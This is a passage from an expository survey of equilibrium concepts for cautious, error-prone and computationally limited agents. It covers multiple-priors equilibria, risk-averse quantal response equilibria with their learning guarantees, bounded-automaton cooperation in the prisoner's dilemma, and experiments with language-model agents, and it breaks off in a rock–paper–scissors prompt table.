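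The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each agent chooses a number from a closed interval, such as how much electricity to use, and a coordinator tells the agents how the group is behaving. The adjusted function must be strictly concave. The random part of an agent's reward comes from outside the game, with fixed probabilities, so opponents' unpredictability is never the source of risk. The method is therefore useful for coordination problems but not for games like Crawford's, in which the players have conflicting interests and must be unpredictable to each other.

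### When the probabilities are unknown

An agent that meets an opponent for the first time may not have a single probability distribution in mind. In the "multiple priors" model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent considers a set of distributions possible and values each strategy at its lowest expected utility under any of them. This is more cautious than the smooth model, which averages over the possible distributions.

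*Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* (Klibanoff, 1996) used this model to define an "equilibrium with uncertainty aversion". Each player has a strategy and a set of beliefs about the others. The strategy must be best by the cautious standard, and the set of beliefs must include what the others actually do.

Klibanoff's definition ranges from Nash equilibrium to maximin play, depending on how large each player's set of beliefs is. If each set contains only one distribution, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If each set contains every possible distribution, all players use maximin strategies, which make their worst expected payoff as high as possible.

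This kind of caution can make an agent want to randomise. Suppose the row player in the 4-and-1 game values money linearly but has no idea what the column player will do. Either pure action could leave it with nothing, but choosing the first action with probability 1/5 gives it an expected $0.80 whatever the column player does, so it strictly prefers this mixture.

Lo points out that mixing protects the agent only if it thinks of its opponent's action as already fixed when it tosses the coin. If it thinks the coin comes first, the toss decides which of two uncertain bets it will face, and the multiple priors model does not specify how the agent would value such a toss.

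Caution can also lower players' payoffs. In one of Klibanoff's examples, two players each get 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If each is completely uncertain about what the other will do, each chooses the first action with probability one-third. This guarantees each of them an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than they would get by coordinating on either action.

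Lo considers such complete uncertainty unreasonable when players know each other well. In a "beliefs equilibrium", every distribution in a player's set can put weight only on the opponent's best replies. This extends equilibrium in beliefs from single distributions to sets. In the coordination game, a player that knows its opponent is completely uncertain can work out that the opponent will mix one-third to two-thirds, so it cannot be completely uncertain itself.

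In the 4-and-1 game with two players that value money linearly, Lo's definition allows the row player to be completely uncertain about what the column player will do. The row player mixes its strategies with probabilities one-fifth and four-fifths, which makes the column player indifferent among all its strategies, so the row player cannot rule any of them out. Both players can be completely uncertain only in games where every strategy is a maximin strategy.

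The two definitions differ most when one action is clearly bad. In another of Klibanoff's games, player 1 does better by choosing "up" than "down" whatever player 2 does. If player 2 chooses "right", it gets 2 against up but loses 100 against down. If it chooses "left", it gets nothing against up and 4 against down. A player 2 that is sure player 1 is rational chooses right. Klibanoff's definition also allows player 2 to consider any probability of down from zero to 5% possible. Player 2 then does best by choosing left with probability 51/53, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.08 whatever player 1 does. Its worst-case expected payoff would be zero if it always chose left and −3.1 if it always chose right. Lo's definition rules out such beliefs because down is never a best reply. Klibanoff offers a refinement that also excludes them.

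Lo's stricter definition keeps play closer to the classical prediction. Every beliefs equilibrium of a two-player game contains a Nash equilibrium, and the players' strategies are also best replies to it. Someone who sees only the players' actions in one game therefore cannot tell whether they are averse to uncertainty.

Uncertainty about the payoffs themselves can lead to different behaviour, and sometimes to better results. Lo describes a variation on the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator has an uncertain payoff. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets nothing, and the defector gets 10 or 1, depending on an unknown state of the world. In the state where one player would get 10 as the only defector, the other would get 1.

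If both players assign the same probabilities to the two states, their expected payoffs from defecting against a cooperator add up to 11. At least one of them therefore expects more than 5 and will defect, and the other will then defect too. But if both think the probability of each state could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, each values defection at its own worst case, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Both then prefer to cooperate, and each gets 5 instead of 2.

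## Can risk-averse agents that make errors learn an equilibrium?

Even when a game has a Nash equilibrium, agents may be unable to find one in a reasonable time. Some researchers have therefore studied agents that are risk-averse and make errors. If these agents are cautious enough about each other's unpredictability and make enough errors, simple learning methods provably lead them to an equilibrium, whatever the game's payoffs. This equilibrium is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and reaching it can require a great deal of caution and error.

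### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

There are fast methods for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. For two-player games in general, the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. A fast method for it would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, and nobody has found one. If no method can find an equilibrium quickly, it is doubtful that learning agents will play it.

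Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to reach. As in a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution and recommends each player's part, but the players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to a fixed action instead. Agents approach the set of these equilibria if they all learn without regret, meaning here that no fixed action would have earned an agent more on average in the long run. Many simple learning methods guarantee this.

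However, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that are always worse than some alternative (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024, *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*). Suppose two agents each get 1 if they meet at the same station, north or south, and each can also go north and throw away 0.1. Half the time, a mediator tells both to go north and throw away 0.1, and the other half it tells both to go south, so each earns 0.95 on average. An agent that committed to a single action instead would earn at most 0.5, because the other agent would be at the same station only half the time. Obeying the mediator is therefore an equilibrium, even though going north and throwing away 0.1 is always worse than just going north.

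### Quantal response equilibrium

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe people who make errors. Each player takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. In the most common version, the logit rule, the probability of action a is

π(a) = exp(U(a)/ε) / Σ exp(U(b)/ε)

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all actions b, and ε is an error parameter. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, a player with ε = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time. With ε = 0.1 it almost always does, and with ε = 10 it does so about 52% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual strategies.

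Errors can change an equilibrium substantially. In the game with stakes of $4 and $1, two expected-money maximisers each choose their first action 20% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. With logit errors and ε = 1, the row player does so about 49% of the time and the column player about 19%. The row player now chooses its first action more often because it can win $4 by doing so, whereas in the Nash equilibrium its probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs.

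An agent also follows the logit rule if it maximises its expected payoff plus ε times the entropy of its strategy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Developers often add such a bonus in reinforcement learning so that agents keep exploring. A related penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to keep an agent close to a reference policy π₀. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(a) × exp(U(a)/ε), which is the logit rule again if π₀ gives all actions equal probability. Developers train many language models with a penalty of this kind, so the theory of quantal responses applies to them.

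Large errors also make an equilibrium easier to compute, but how large they must be depends on the payoffs, which an agent's designer may not know in advance. Errors alone do not make an agent cautious. *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, notes that quantal response equilibrium uses expected reward, so good average results can offset a rare disaster.

### Risk as an imagined adversary

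Mazumdar and colleagues add caution with convex risk measures, which come from mathematical finance. A risk measure ρ gives each uncertain payoff X a number, and an agent prefers a lower number. It is convex if it meets three conditions:

- Monotonicity: a payoff that is never lower than another is never riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount m lowers the risk by exactly m.
- Convexity: a blend of two payoffs is no riskier than the average of their separate risks.

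The agent that subtracts variance from the mean fails the first condition because it can turn down a free lottery ticket. The third condition is about blending the payoffs themselves, as an investor does by holding two shares, rather than tossing a coin to choose between them. For example, half of a bet that pays 4 on heads plus half of a bet that pays 4 on tails pays 2 whichever way the coin lands.

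Every convex risk measure over a finite set of outcomes has a second, "dual" form:

ρ(X) = the maximum over p of [the average of −X under p, minus D(p)]

The agent in effect imagines an adversary who replaces the true probabilities with worse ones, p, but must pay a price D(p) for the distortion. If the price is the KL divergence from the true probabilities divided by τ, the result is entropic risk, and the payoff is worth

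−ρ(X) = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τX))

A higher τ lowers the penalty for distortion and makes the agent more cautious. The agent uses the plain average as τ approaches zero and considers only the worst case as τ grows without limit.

With τ = 1, the formula gives an even chance of 4 or 0 a value of −log(0.5 × e⁻⁴ + 0.5 × e⁰), or about 0.675. In the dual form, the adversary cuts the chance of winning 4 from 50% to 1.8%, which lowers the average payoff from 2 to 0.072. Adding the penalty for this distortion, 0.603, to the lowered average gives the same 0.675.

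A sure 1.5 is therefore better than the gamble. An agent that also makes logit errors with ε = 1 takes the sure amount about 70% of the time, because it values that amount 0.825 more than the gamble. Without risk aversion, it would do so only 38% of the time.

### Caution about others but not oneself

In the model of Mazumdar and colleagues, the true probabilities are the other players' mixed strategies, and the imagined adversary distorts them. Each agent is averse to the others' randomness but not to its own. The model has two versions:

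- In the action-dependent version, the agent works out the risk of each of its own actions separately and then averages over its own coin toss.
- In the aggregate version, the agent first averages its payoff over its own coin toss, for each action the others might take, and then applies the risk measure to those averages.

Each agent also has an error term like the entropy bonus. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), each agent plays its best mixed strategy given the others' strategies, after accounting for risk and errors.

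An RQE always exists, even without the error term. A game may have no Nash equilibrium if its agents dislike their own randomness, because they will not mix (randomise between actions). In the RQE model, an agent's own mixing adds no risk. In the action-dependent version, mixing two equally good actions is as good as taking either. In the aggregate version it can be better, because mixing reduces risk in the same way as diversifying investments. The best replies therefore form a convex set, as the standard existence proof requires.

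In the 4-and-1 game, the action-dependent and aggregate versions have different equilibria when the row player has entropic risk with τ = 1, the column player maximises expected money, and neither makes errors. In the action-dependent version, the column player chooses its first action 39% of the time, which makes the row player indifferent between its two actions and so willing to mix. The row player chooses its own first action 20% of the time, which makes the column player indifferent too. In the aggregate version, both players choose their first action 20% of the time, as in the ordinary equilibrium. The row player then expects $0.80 whichever action the column player takes, so it faces no risk that it cares about, and it strictly prefers this mixture to either action alone.

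### Where the model departs from expected utility

Entropic risk by itself is compatible with expected utility. It ranks gambles in the same order as the expected value of the concave utility function −exp(−τx), so an expected-utility maximiser with that function would also be indifferent at 39%.

These agents depart from expected utility maximisation because they treat their own randomness differently from their opponent's. In the action-dependent version, an agent with τ = 1 that tosses a coin to choose between a sure 4 and a sure 0 values the result at 2. If its opponent's coin produces the same two outcomes, the agent values the result at 0.675. The two lotteries are identical, so no utility function over the outcomes can account for both values.

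Other penalties for distorting probabilities also violate the independence axiom when all the randomness comes from the opponent. One of the model's main examples is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the true and distorted probabilities in the KL formula. With τ = 1, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of 4 or 0 and a certain payoff of about 0.91. Independence requires it to remain indifferent if we halve the chance of winning in both options. But it values a one-in-four chance of 4 at about 0.42 and a one-in-two chance of 0.91 at about 0.36. This resembles the Allais pattern, since certainty makes the smaller prize more attractive.

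### Why a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

Risk aversion also changes games of pure conflict. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit whenever their actions match, and player 2 chooses its first action 30% of the time. If player 1 raises the probability of its own first action from 20% to 40%, the average payment falls from 0.62 to 0.54, so player 2 is better off.

Player 1 can be better off too. In the aggregate version, its worst average result over player 2's two actions rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With τ = 10, player 1 cares mostly about this worst result, and its valuation of the game rises from about 0.32 to 0.49. The players' money payoffs still sum to zero, but their valuations don't, because each player weights the outcomes with its own distorted probabilities. So fast methods that rely on one player's gain being the other's loss no longer apply directly.

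### How the adversaries help

The main theorem turns each imagined adversary into a player, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. Let π₁ and π₂ be the agents' strategies and p₁ the distorted version of π₂ that agent 1's adversary chooses. Agent 1 and its adversary minimise these losses:

Agent 1: −U₁(π₁, p₁) − D₁(p₁, π₂) + ε₁ν(π₁)

Adversary 1: U₁(π₁, p₁) + D₁(p₁, π₂) − ξ₁ν(π₂)

Here U₁ is agent 1's average payoff, D₁ is the penalty for distortion and ν is the error term, such as negative entropy. The adversary controls only p₁, so the last term doesn't affect its choice. That term makes the adversary's loss concave in agent 2's strategy, and ξ₁ is the smallest number that achieves this. ξ₁ is smaller when the agent is more risk-averse.

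If we add the two losses, the payoffs and the price of distortion cancel, leaving ε₁ν(π₁) − ξ₁ν(π₂). The other pair leaves ε₂ν(π₂) − ξ₂ν(π₁). A suitably weighted sum of all four losses is convex in the agents' strategies exactly when

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂

The proof then has three steps:

1. Take any coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game and replace it with each player's average strategy. Because every loss is concave in the other players' strategies, no player's loss falls when all of them switch to these averages.
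2. Because the weighted sum of the losses is convex, the sum cannot rise either. Every player's loss therefore stays the same.
3. No player can now gain by deviating from the averages, so they are a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game. The two agents' parts of it are an RQE of the original game.

If the agents and their adversaries all use no-regret learning, the agents' average strategies approach an RQE, because no-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria. An agent can simulate its own adversary if it knows or can estimate the other agent's mixed strategy.

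The condition does not depend on the game's payoffs, so parameters that satisfy it work for every two-player game. For two pairings of risk and errors, ξ is 1/τ, and the condition becomes ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1. If both agents have ε = 0.5, the product of their τ values must be at least 4, so two equally cautious agents each need τ of at least 2. One agent can make few errors if the other makes more or if either is more cautious.

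The two pairings are reverse KL with logit errors, and entropic risk with "log-barrier" errors, which replace negative entropy with −Σ log π(a). Log-barrier errors become rarer only slowly as the action gets worse. With ε = 1 and two actions, an agent chooses an action that is 10 units worse than the other about 9% of the time, compared with about once in 22,000 choices with logit errors. The theorem does not cover entropic risk with logit errors, because no finite ξ works when the other agent's probabilities can approach zero.

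With more than two players, each agent's ε must be at least the sum of the ξ values that the others' risk aversion requires. If all n players have the same parameters and ξ = 1/τ, then ε × τ must be at least n − 1. Ten agents therefore need nine times as much risk aversion as two, or an error parameter nine times as large.

### Human play and a cliff

Mazumdar and colleagues used 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments with people to check whether realistic behaviour can satisfy the condition. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had studied 12 of the games, and Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey had studied the other. In that game, each player chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10.

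For every game, they found parameters within the guaranteed range that reproduced people's average strategies to within 1%. This shows that the range includes human-like play, but it is weak evidence that people play an RQE, because the model has four adjustable parameters and only two numbers to match in each game (the average probability of each player's first action). A stronger test would estimate the parameters from some games and use them to predict play in others.

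The model extends to Markov games with a fixed number of steps, in which agents may also be averse to randomness in the environment. The method starts at the last step, computes an RQE in every state, and uses the values as payoffs for the step before. If the agents must first estimate the environment from samples, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples for each combination of state and joint action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the method is practical only for small groups.

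Mazumdar and colleagues demonstrated the method on a six-by-six grid with a cliff. Two agents headed for separate goals, and each step went in the intended direction 90% of the time, or 50% when the agents were close together. With one set of parameters, agent 1 took a longer route away from the cliff, and agent 2 stayed out of agent 1's way and never reached its goal. With another set, both agents reached their goals by riskier routes, and agent 1 waited in a corner until agent 2 had passed. The method used full knowledge of the grid, so these runs illustrate the equilibrium but do not show that agents can learn it from experience.

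### Games without a fixed end

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study games with no last step, where agents cannot work backwards from the end. Their method repeatedly updates the value of every state, using the current reward plus γ times the RQE value of the next state, where γ is the discount factor. If every update shrinks the difference between any two sets of values, the values converge to a single solution. This convergence is notable because even coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute in such games if each agent must follow one policy throughout.

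The updates shrink these differences only if the RQE does not react too strongly to small changes in payoffs and the future does not count for too much. The guarantee requires γ to be below

α / [α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)]

where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions, L limits how fast the price of distortion can change, and α measures how strongly the risk and error terms stabilise the game. With two actions each and α = L = 1, γ must be below about 0.15. A reward two steps away would then count for only about 2% of its value, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors above 0.9.

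The theorem also requires the penalty for distortion to be a metric, which the KL divergence is not. This conflicts with its assumption that the penalty is strongly convex. Under a metric, the distance from one distribution to another through their midpoint is at least the direct distance, but strong convexity makes it less. The theorem therefore cannot apply to any metric in the usual, symmetric sense.

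Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, extended the result to entropic risk with log-barrier errors, although γ must still be below some threshold. They also relaxed the condition on the agents to 16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1 by giving the players different weights in the proof. For two identical agents, ε × τ must now be more than ¼, rather than at least 1. The new condition also guarantees that the RQE of a two-player, one-step game is unique.

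The learning method has an "actor", which adjusts each agent's policy, and a "critic", which estimates the values of actions. The actor learns faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so that the policies stay close to the RQE for the current estimates. The method provably converges from sampled play if the agents keep visiting every state and trying every action.

Zhang and Mazumdar tested this approach in three settings:

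- In an inspection game, one agent decided whether to comply and the other whether to audit. Ordinary gradient descent never settled. With ε = 0.2, it converged faster as τ rose, and the more cautious agents complied more and audited less. At this ε, the guarantee requires τ above 1.25.
- In a grid game, two agents chose between cooperating and defecting. Ten runs with risk aversion learned faster and gave much more consistent rewards than ten without it. Two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, were also unstable over five runs each.
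- In a game of tag, two chasers learned to catch a runner with a fixed policy. Over five runs, risk aversion made learning more consistent and left the final rewards about the same.

Some of these experiments used parameters outside the range covered by the theorem's guarantee, so mild risk aversion may help in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. With so few runs and games, it is hard to know how often.

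*Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) covers a related extension to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population and is averse to uncertainty about how that population starts out.

### Large state spaces

The methods so far either keep a separate value for every state or lack guarantees. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, such as positions or distances, so the agents need to learn only a weight for each feature.

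The guarantee bounds the total agents could have gained by deviating over K episodes. One part of the bound grows with the square root of K, so its average per episode approaches zero. The other part comes from errors in estimating risk and solving for the equilibrium, and it grows in proportion to K. If those errors don't shrink, the agents end up near an equilibrium but may never reach it.

An RQE can also be more stable than a Nash equilibrium when the agents can only estimate their payoffs. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose their first action and α if both choose their second. A rule that picks the better of the two pure Nash equilibria switches from one to the other when an estimate of α moves from 0.99 to 1.01. With enough risk aversion and error, the RQE changes only slightly.

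The RQE is unique only for some parameters, although Gonzales and colleagues describe it as unique by construction. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equilibria. Either of two agents can do a task that gives both a payoff of 1, and an agent that does it loses 0.4. With logit errors and ε = 0.2, agents without risk aversion have one equilibrium in which they contribute equally often and two in which one agent does most of the work. The two unequal equilibria disappear only when the risk-aversion parameter τ exceeds about 0.83.

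Gonzales and colleagues compared their method with one that computes Nash equilibria and one that uses quantal responses without risk aversion. In a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, two agents got 4 each for hunting stag together and 2 each for hunting hare, while hunting stag alone paid nothing. The least cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team. The most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. (In these experiments a lower τ means more caution, the reverse of the paper's own definition.)

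The cautious agents kept a larger share of their reward when a partner sometimes took the wrong action, but their reward was much smaller to begin with. A team that starts at 60 would have to lose two-thirds of its reward to fall to 20.

The benefit of risk aversion was clearer in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Risk-averse agents did about as well with their training partners as agents without risk aversion, and the Nash method did worse. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while the Nash method, the quantal response method and the less risk-averse agents kept under 40%. Quantal responses without risk aversion also did no better than the Nash method with unfamiliar partners, so the advantage seems to come from risk aversion rather than from errors.

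### Language models trained against an adversary

Qu and colleagues applied the idea to small language models. Two models debated school mathematics problems over three rounds, and each saw the other's previous answers. During training, each model practised with an adversarial partner that could deviate from the real one but was penalised for deviating. For comparison, they trained other models with the same kind of algorithm but without the adversary.

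The researchers then paired models that had not trained together and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the right answer. Training against an adversary raised accuracy in all six pairings. The smallest gain was from 60.5% to 62.2% and the largest from 71.1% to 84.8%. The models also did better with an untrained partner from another family. One model with 0.6 billion parameters improved its accuracy from 58.7% to 67.1%.

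This suggests that training for strategic caution is practical for language models, but it does not test the theory of learnable equilibria. The experiment used τ = 10 and ε = 0, so the product in the condition is zero, well outside the range where the guarantee holds. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and because they shared a goal, they never had to be unpredictable to each other.

### Could ordinary agents meet the condition?

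In these studies, researchers chose the parameters for training or fitted them to human play, rather than measuring them in AI agents already in use. Existing measurements of risk attitudes give a rough idea of what the condition would require. In experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 treated an even chance of 20 points or nothing as worth about 9.49 points, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.01 per point under entropic risk.

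Two such agents would meet even the weaker condition only if ε were above about 24 points. With log-barrier errors of that size, an agent offered a choice between 20 points and nothing would take the 20 points only about 60% of the time. This does not measure how GPT-5.6 would play, because an agent may be more cautious about opponents than about coin tosses. But agents that are nearly risk-neutral and rarely make mistakes are far from the range where the guarantee applies.

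Designers can choose the parameters for agents they train themselves, but changing an agent's objective also changes what counts as an equilibrium. At an RQE, no agent can improve its own combination of payoff, risk and error terms by deviating, but it may still be able to raise its average payoff. An owner who cares only about that average would then have a reason to retrain the agent, so the RQE is a stable prediction only if owners keep their agents' risk aversion and errors in place.

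## What changes when thinking is limited or costly?

The agents in an RQE make random errors, but an agent may also play imperfectly because finding the best action takes more time, memory or money than it can spare. Models of such limits usually keep expected utility as the objective, and either subtract a penalty for computation or limit how much an agent can use. These limits can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium, but they can also let players cooperate where players without them would not.

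### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a single player who sees a large odd number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. But if the number is long enough, the computation isn't worth the extra dollar, so a sensible player takes the $1.

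In their general model, each player chooses a program instead of an action. The program reads the player's private information, may toss coins, and outputs an action. Each run also has a complexity, a number that can represent running time, memory or the length of the program. Utility depends on the actions and the complexities. In the simplest case, it is the payoff from the game minus a penalty for the complexity of the player's own program. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to the other players' programs.

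The model assumes that players know what every program costs to run, and that choosing a program is free. These assumptions fit agents with long experience of a game better than newcomers.

Suppose two players play rock–paper–scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. A program that always plays the same action costs 1, and a program that randomises costs 2. The game then has no equilibrium:

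1. Whatever the opponent does, some single action earns at least as much as any mixture. A player that randomises can switch to that action and save 1, so neither player randomises in equilibrium.
2. If neither player randomises, at least one of them is not winning. That player can switch to the action that beats the other's.

The argument works for any extra penalty on randomising, however small. These players resemble agents that dislike mixing, but they maximise expected utility and refuse to randomise only because of the penalty. If the extra penalty is 0.01, two players who both randomise evenly could each gain only 0.01 by switching, so they are still close to an equilibrium. An exact equilibrium in beliefs still exists, because if each player thinks the other's three actions are equally likely, all three fixed programs carry the same penalty and are best replies.

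The equilibrium can disappear even when randomising does not directly lower a player's payoff. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later ones reduce the payoff. A program that tosses a fair coin at most 10,000 times gives each action a probability that is a whole number divided by 2^10,000, so no action can have a probability of exactly one-third. There is again no exact equilibrium, although the players can get so close to one that the difference hardly matters.

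Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists if players aren't penalised for randomising. The players must choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, or mixtures of them, and their private information must have finitely many possible values. The game's payoffs and probabilities must also be computable. Each deterministic program works like a pure strategy in an ordinary finite game, with the payoff adjusted for the computation it uses, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Some program must also be able to produce the equilibrium probabilities, which can be irrational numbers. Halpern and Pass showed that at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities, so a program can toss coins until the results determine which action to take.

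Perfect randomness may be unnecessary if the opponent is limited too. Walker and Wooders found that tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be truly random. Halpern and Pass show how imperfect randomising of this general kind can be part of an equilibrium. The server uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence, and no program below a certain size and speed can guess the next serve much better than chance. Suppose the best program the receiver can run is right 50.1% of the time, and each guess wins or loses one point. Over 100 serves, the program gains 0.2 points on average. If the receiver values the computation this takes at more than 0.2 points, it does better not to guess.

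The revelation principle, which fails under cumulative prospect theory, also fails when thinking is costly, because telling a mediator everything an agent knows may take more computation than the result is worth.

### How a limit on memory can support cooperation

In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does.

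Players who can reason without limit still defect in every round when they know how many rounds they will play. In the last round, cooperating cannot earn any future reward, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Over five rounds each player gets −15, although both could have had 15.

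A limit on memory can block the first step. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the other player's action. One two-state automaton cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. The table gives the highest total an opponent can get against it in five rounds.

| First defection | States needed | Total payoff |
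|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Round 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Round 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Round 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Never | 1 | 15 |

A player can do better than cooperating throughout only by defecting for the first time in round 5, the last round, and that requires five states. An automaton with four states must have returned to an earlier state by round 5. If it has cooperated so far, it cooperated in that state before, so it does so again. When neither player can have more than four states, the two-state automaton is therefore a best reply to itself, and both players get 15. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the general result that in a game of N rounds, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the automata have at least two states but fewer than N. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so limiting the number of states does not guarantee cooperation.

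Abraham Neyman proved a result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that is more surprising because it also covers automata with more than enough states to count the rounds. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the precise statement. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. If a million rounds is long enough for k = 3, the range is from 100 to 10^18 states.

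Halpern and Pass explain that these equilibria make the players remember a short history of random actions, which takes up many states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern designed to use up a machine's states in this way will break down under noise. Neyman shows that the effect also disappears if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds at a high enough rate. The payoffs are then those of the ordinary game, and both players always defect.

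Halpern and Pass get cooperation more simply, by penalising the use of memory. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In their model it needs no memory, because the program receives that move as input. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. In a 50-round game where each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, defecting in the last round adds only about 0.01 to a player's total, so a penalty of 0.011 for using memory outweighs the gain. A program without memory cannot wait until the last round to defect, and defecting earlier loses more than it gains. Both players using tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium.

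In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), Ariel Rubinstein studied players who maximise their average payoff and, among equally good automata, prefer the one with the fewest states. He showed that cooperation cannot be the outcome of a solution, even in an infinitely repeated game. Suppose both players use a two-state automaton that cooperates in one state and punishes defection in the other. If both always cooperate, neither ever uses its punishing state, so each would drop it to save a state. The other player could then defect without punishment.

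In games of pure conflict, the outcome depends on how much more limited one player is than the other. Neyman describes results by Elchanan Ben-Porath on repeated games, such as matching pennies, played by finite automata. An automaton with n states can do about as well as in the ordinary equilibrium by repeating a long random sequence of moves, unless its opponent's size grows exponentially with n. An opponent with at least cⁿ states, for some c above 2, can eventually predict the smaller automaton's moves and win nearly every round.

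### Systematic limits and random errors

Bounded players like these can be exactly optimal within their limits. The four-state automaton makes no random errors, and it always fails to defect in round 5. A player with quantal errors might defect in any round, and is more likely to do so in rounds where defecting raises its payoff.

These models predict different responses to a change in the game. If the reward for defecting alone in the last round rises, the player with quantal errors defects in that round somewhat more often. The player whose payoff falls when it uses memory keeps cooperating until the gain from defecting exceeds that loss, and then switches completely. The four-state automaton does not respond. As another test, Halpern and Pass suggest showing the players a counter of the remaining rounds. This removes the need for memory, so it should change the behaviour of players limited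 by memory.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for the limits on strategic thinking described by level-k theory in language models. In this theory, a level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, four players each had 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing nothing is always best for the individual. People usually start by contributing about half and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

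The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. In their case, the effort of counting rounds cannot explain the lack of defection. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for it. Sampling their answers more randomly made the contributions more varied but did not reproduce the strategic process that makes people's contributions vary.

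Debate is a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Much of the existing theory treats the participants' limits as limits on computation. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute poses the open question of whether other models of bounded rationality would predict different equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, predictions differ even between two ways of limiting the same automata. A cap on the number of states allows cooperation, but a preference for fewer states rules it out.

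### Choosing a prompt instead of an action

A person who uses a language model to play a game controls the action only through the prompt. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) therefore treats prompts as the strategies. Each player has a list of possible prompts, and the player's model turns each prompt into a probability distribution over actions. A pair of prompts is a reasoning equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected payoff by switching to another prompt on its list.

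If each player has a finite list of prompts and may choose among them at random, a reasoning equilibrium always exists, because each prompt works like a pure strategy in an ordinary finite game, as Halpern and Pass's programs do.

Zhu's example is rock–paper–scissors with two prompts per player:

| Player and prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exploit the opponent's most frequent move | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
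| A: choose uniformly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: randomise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: counter the last move | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

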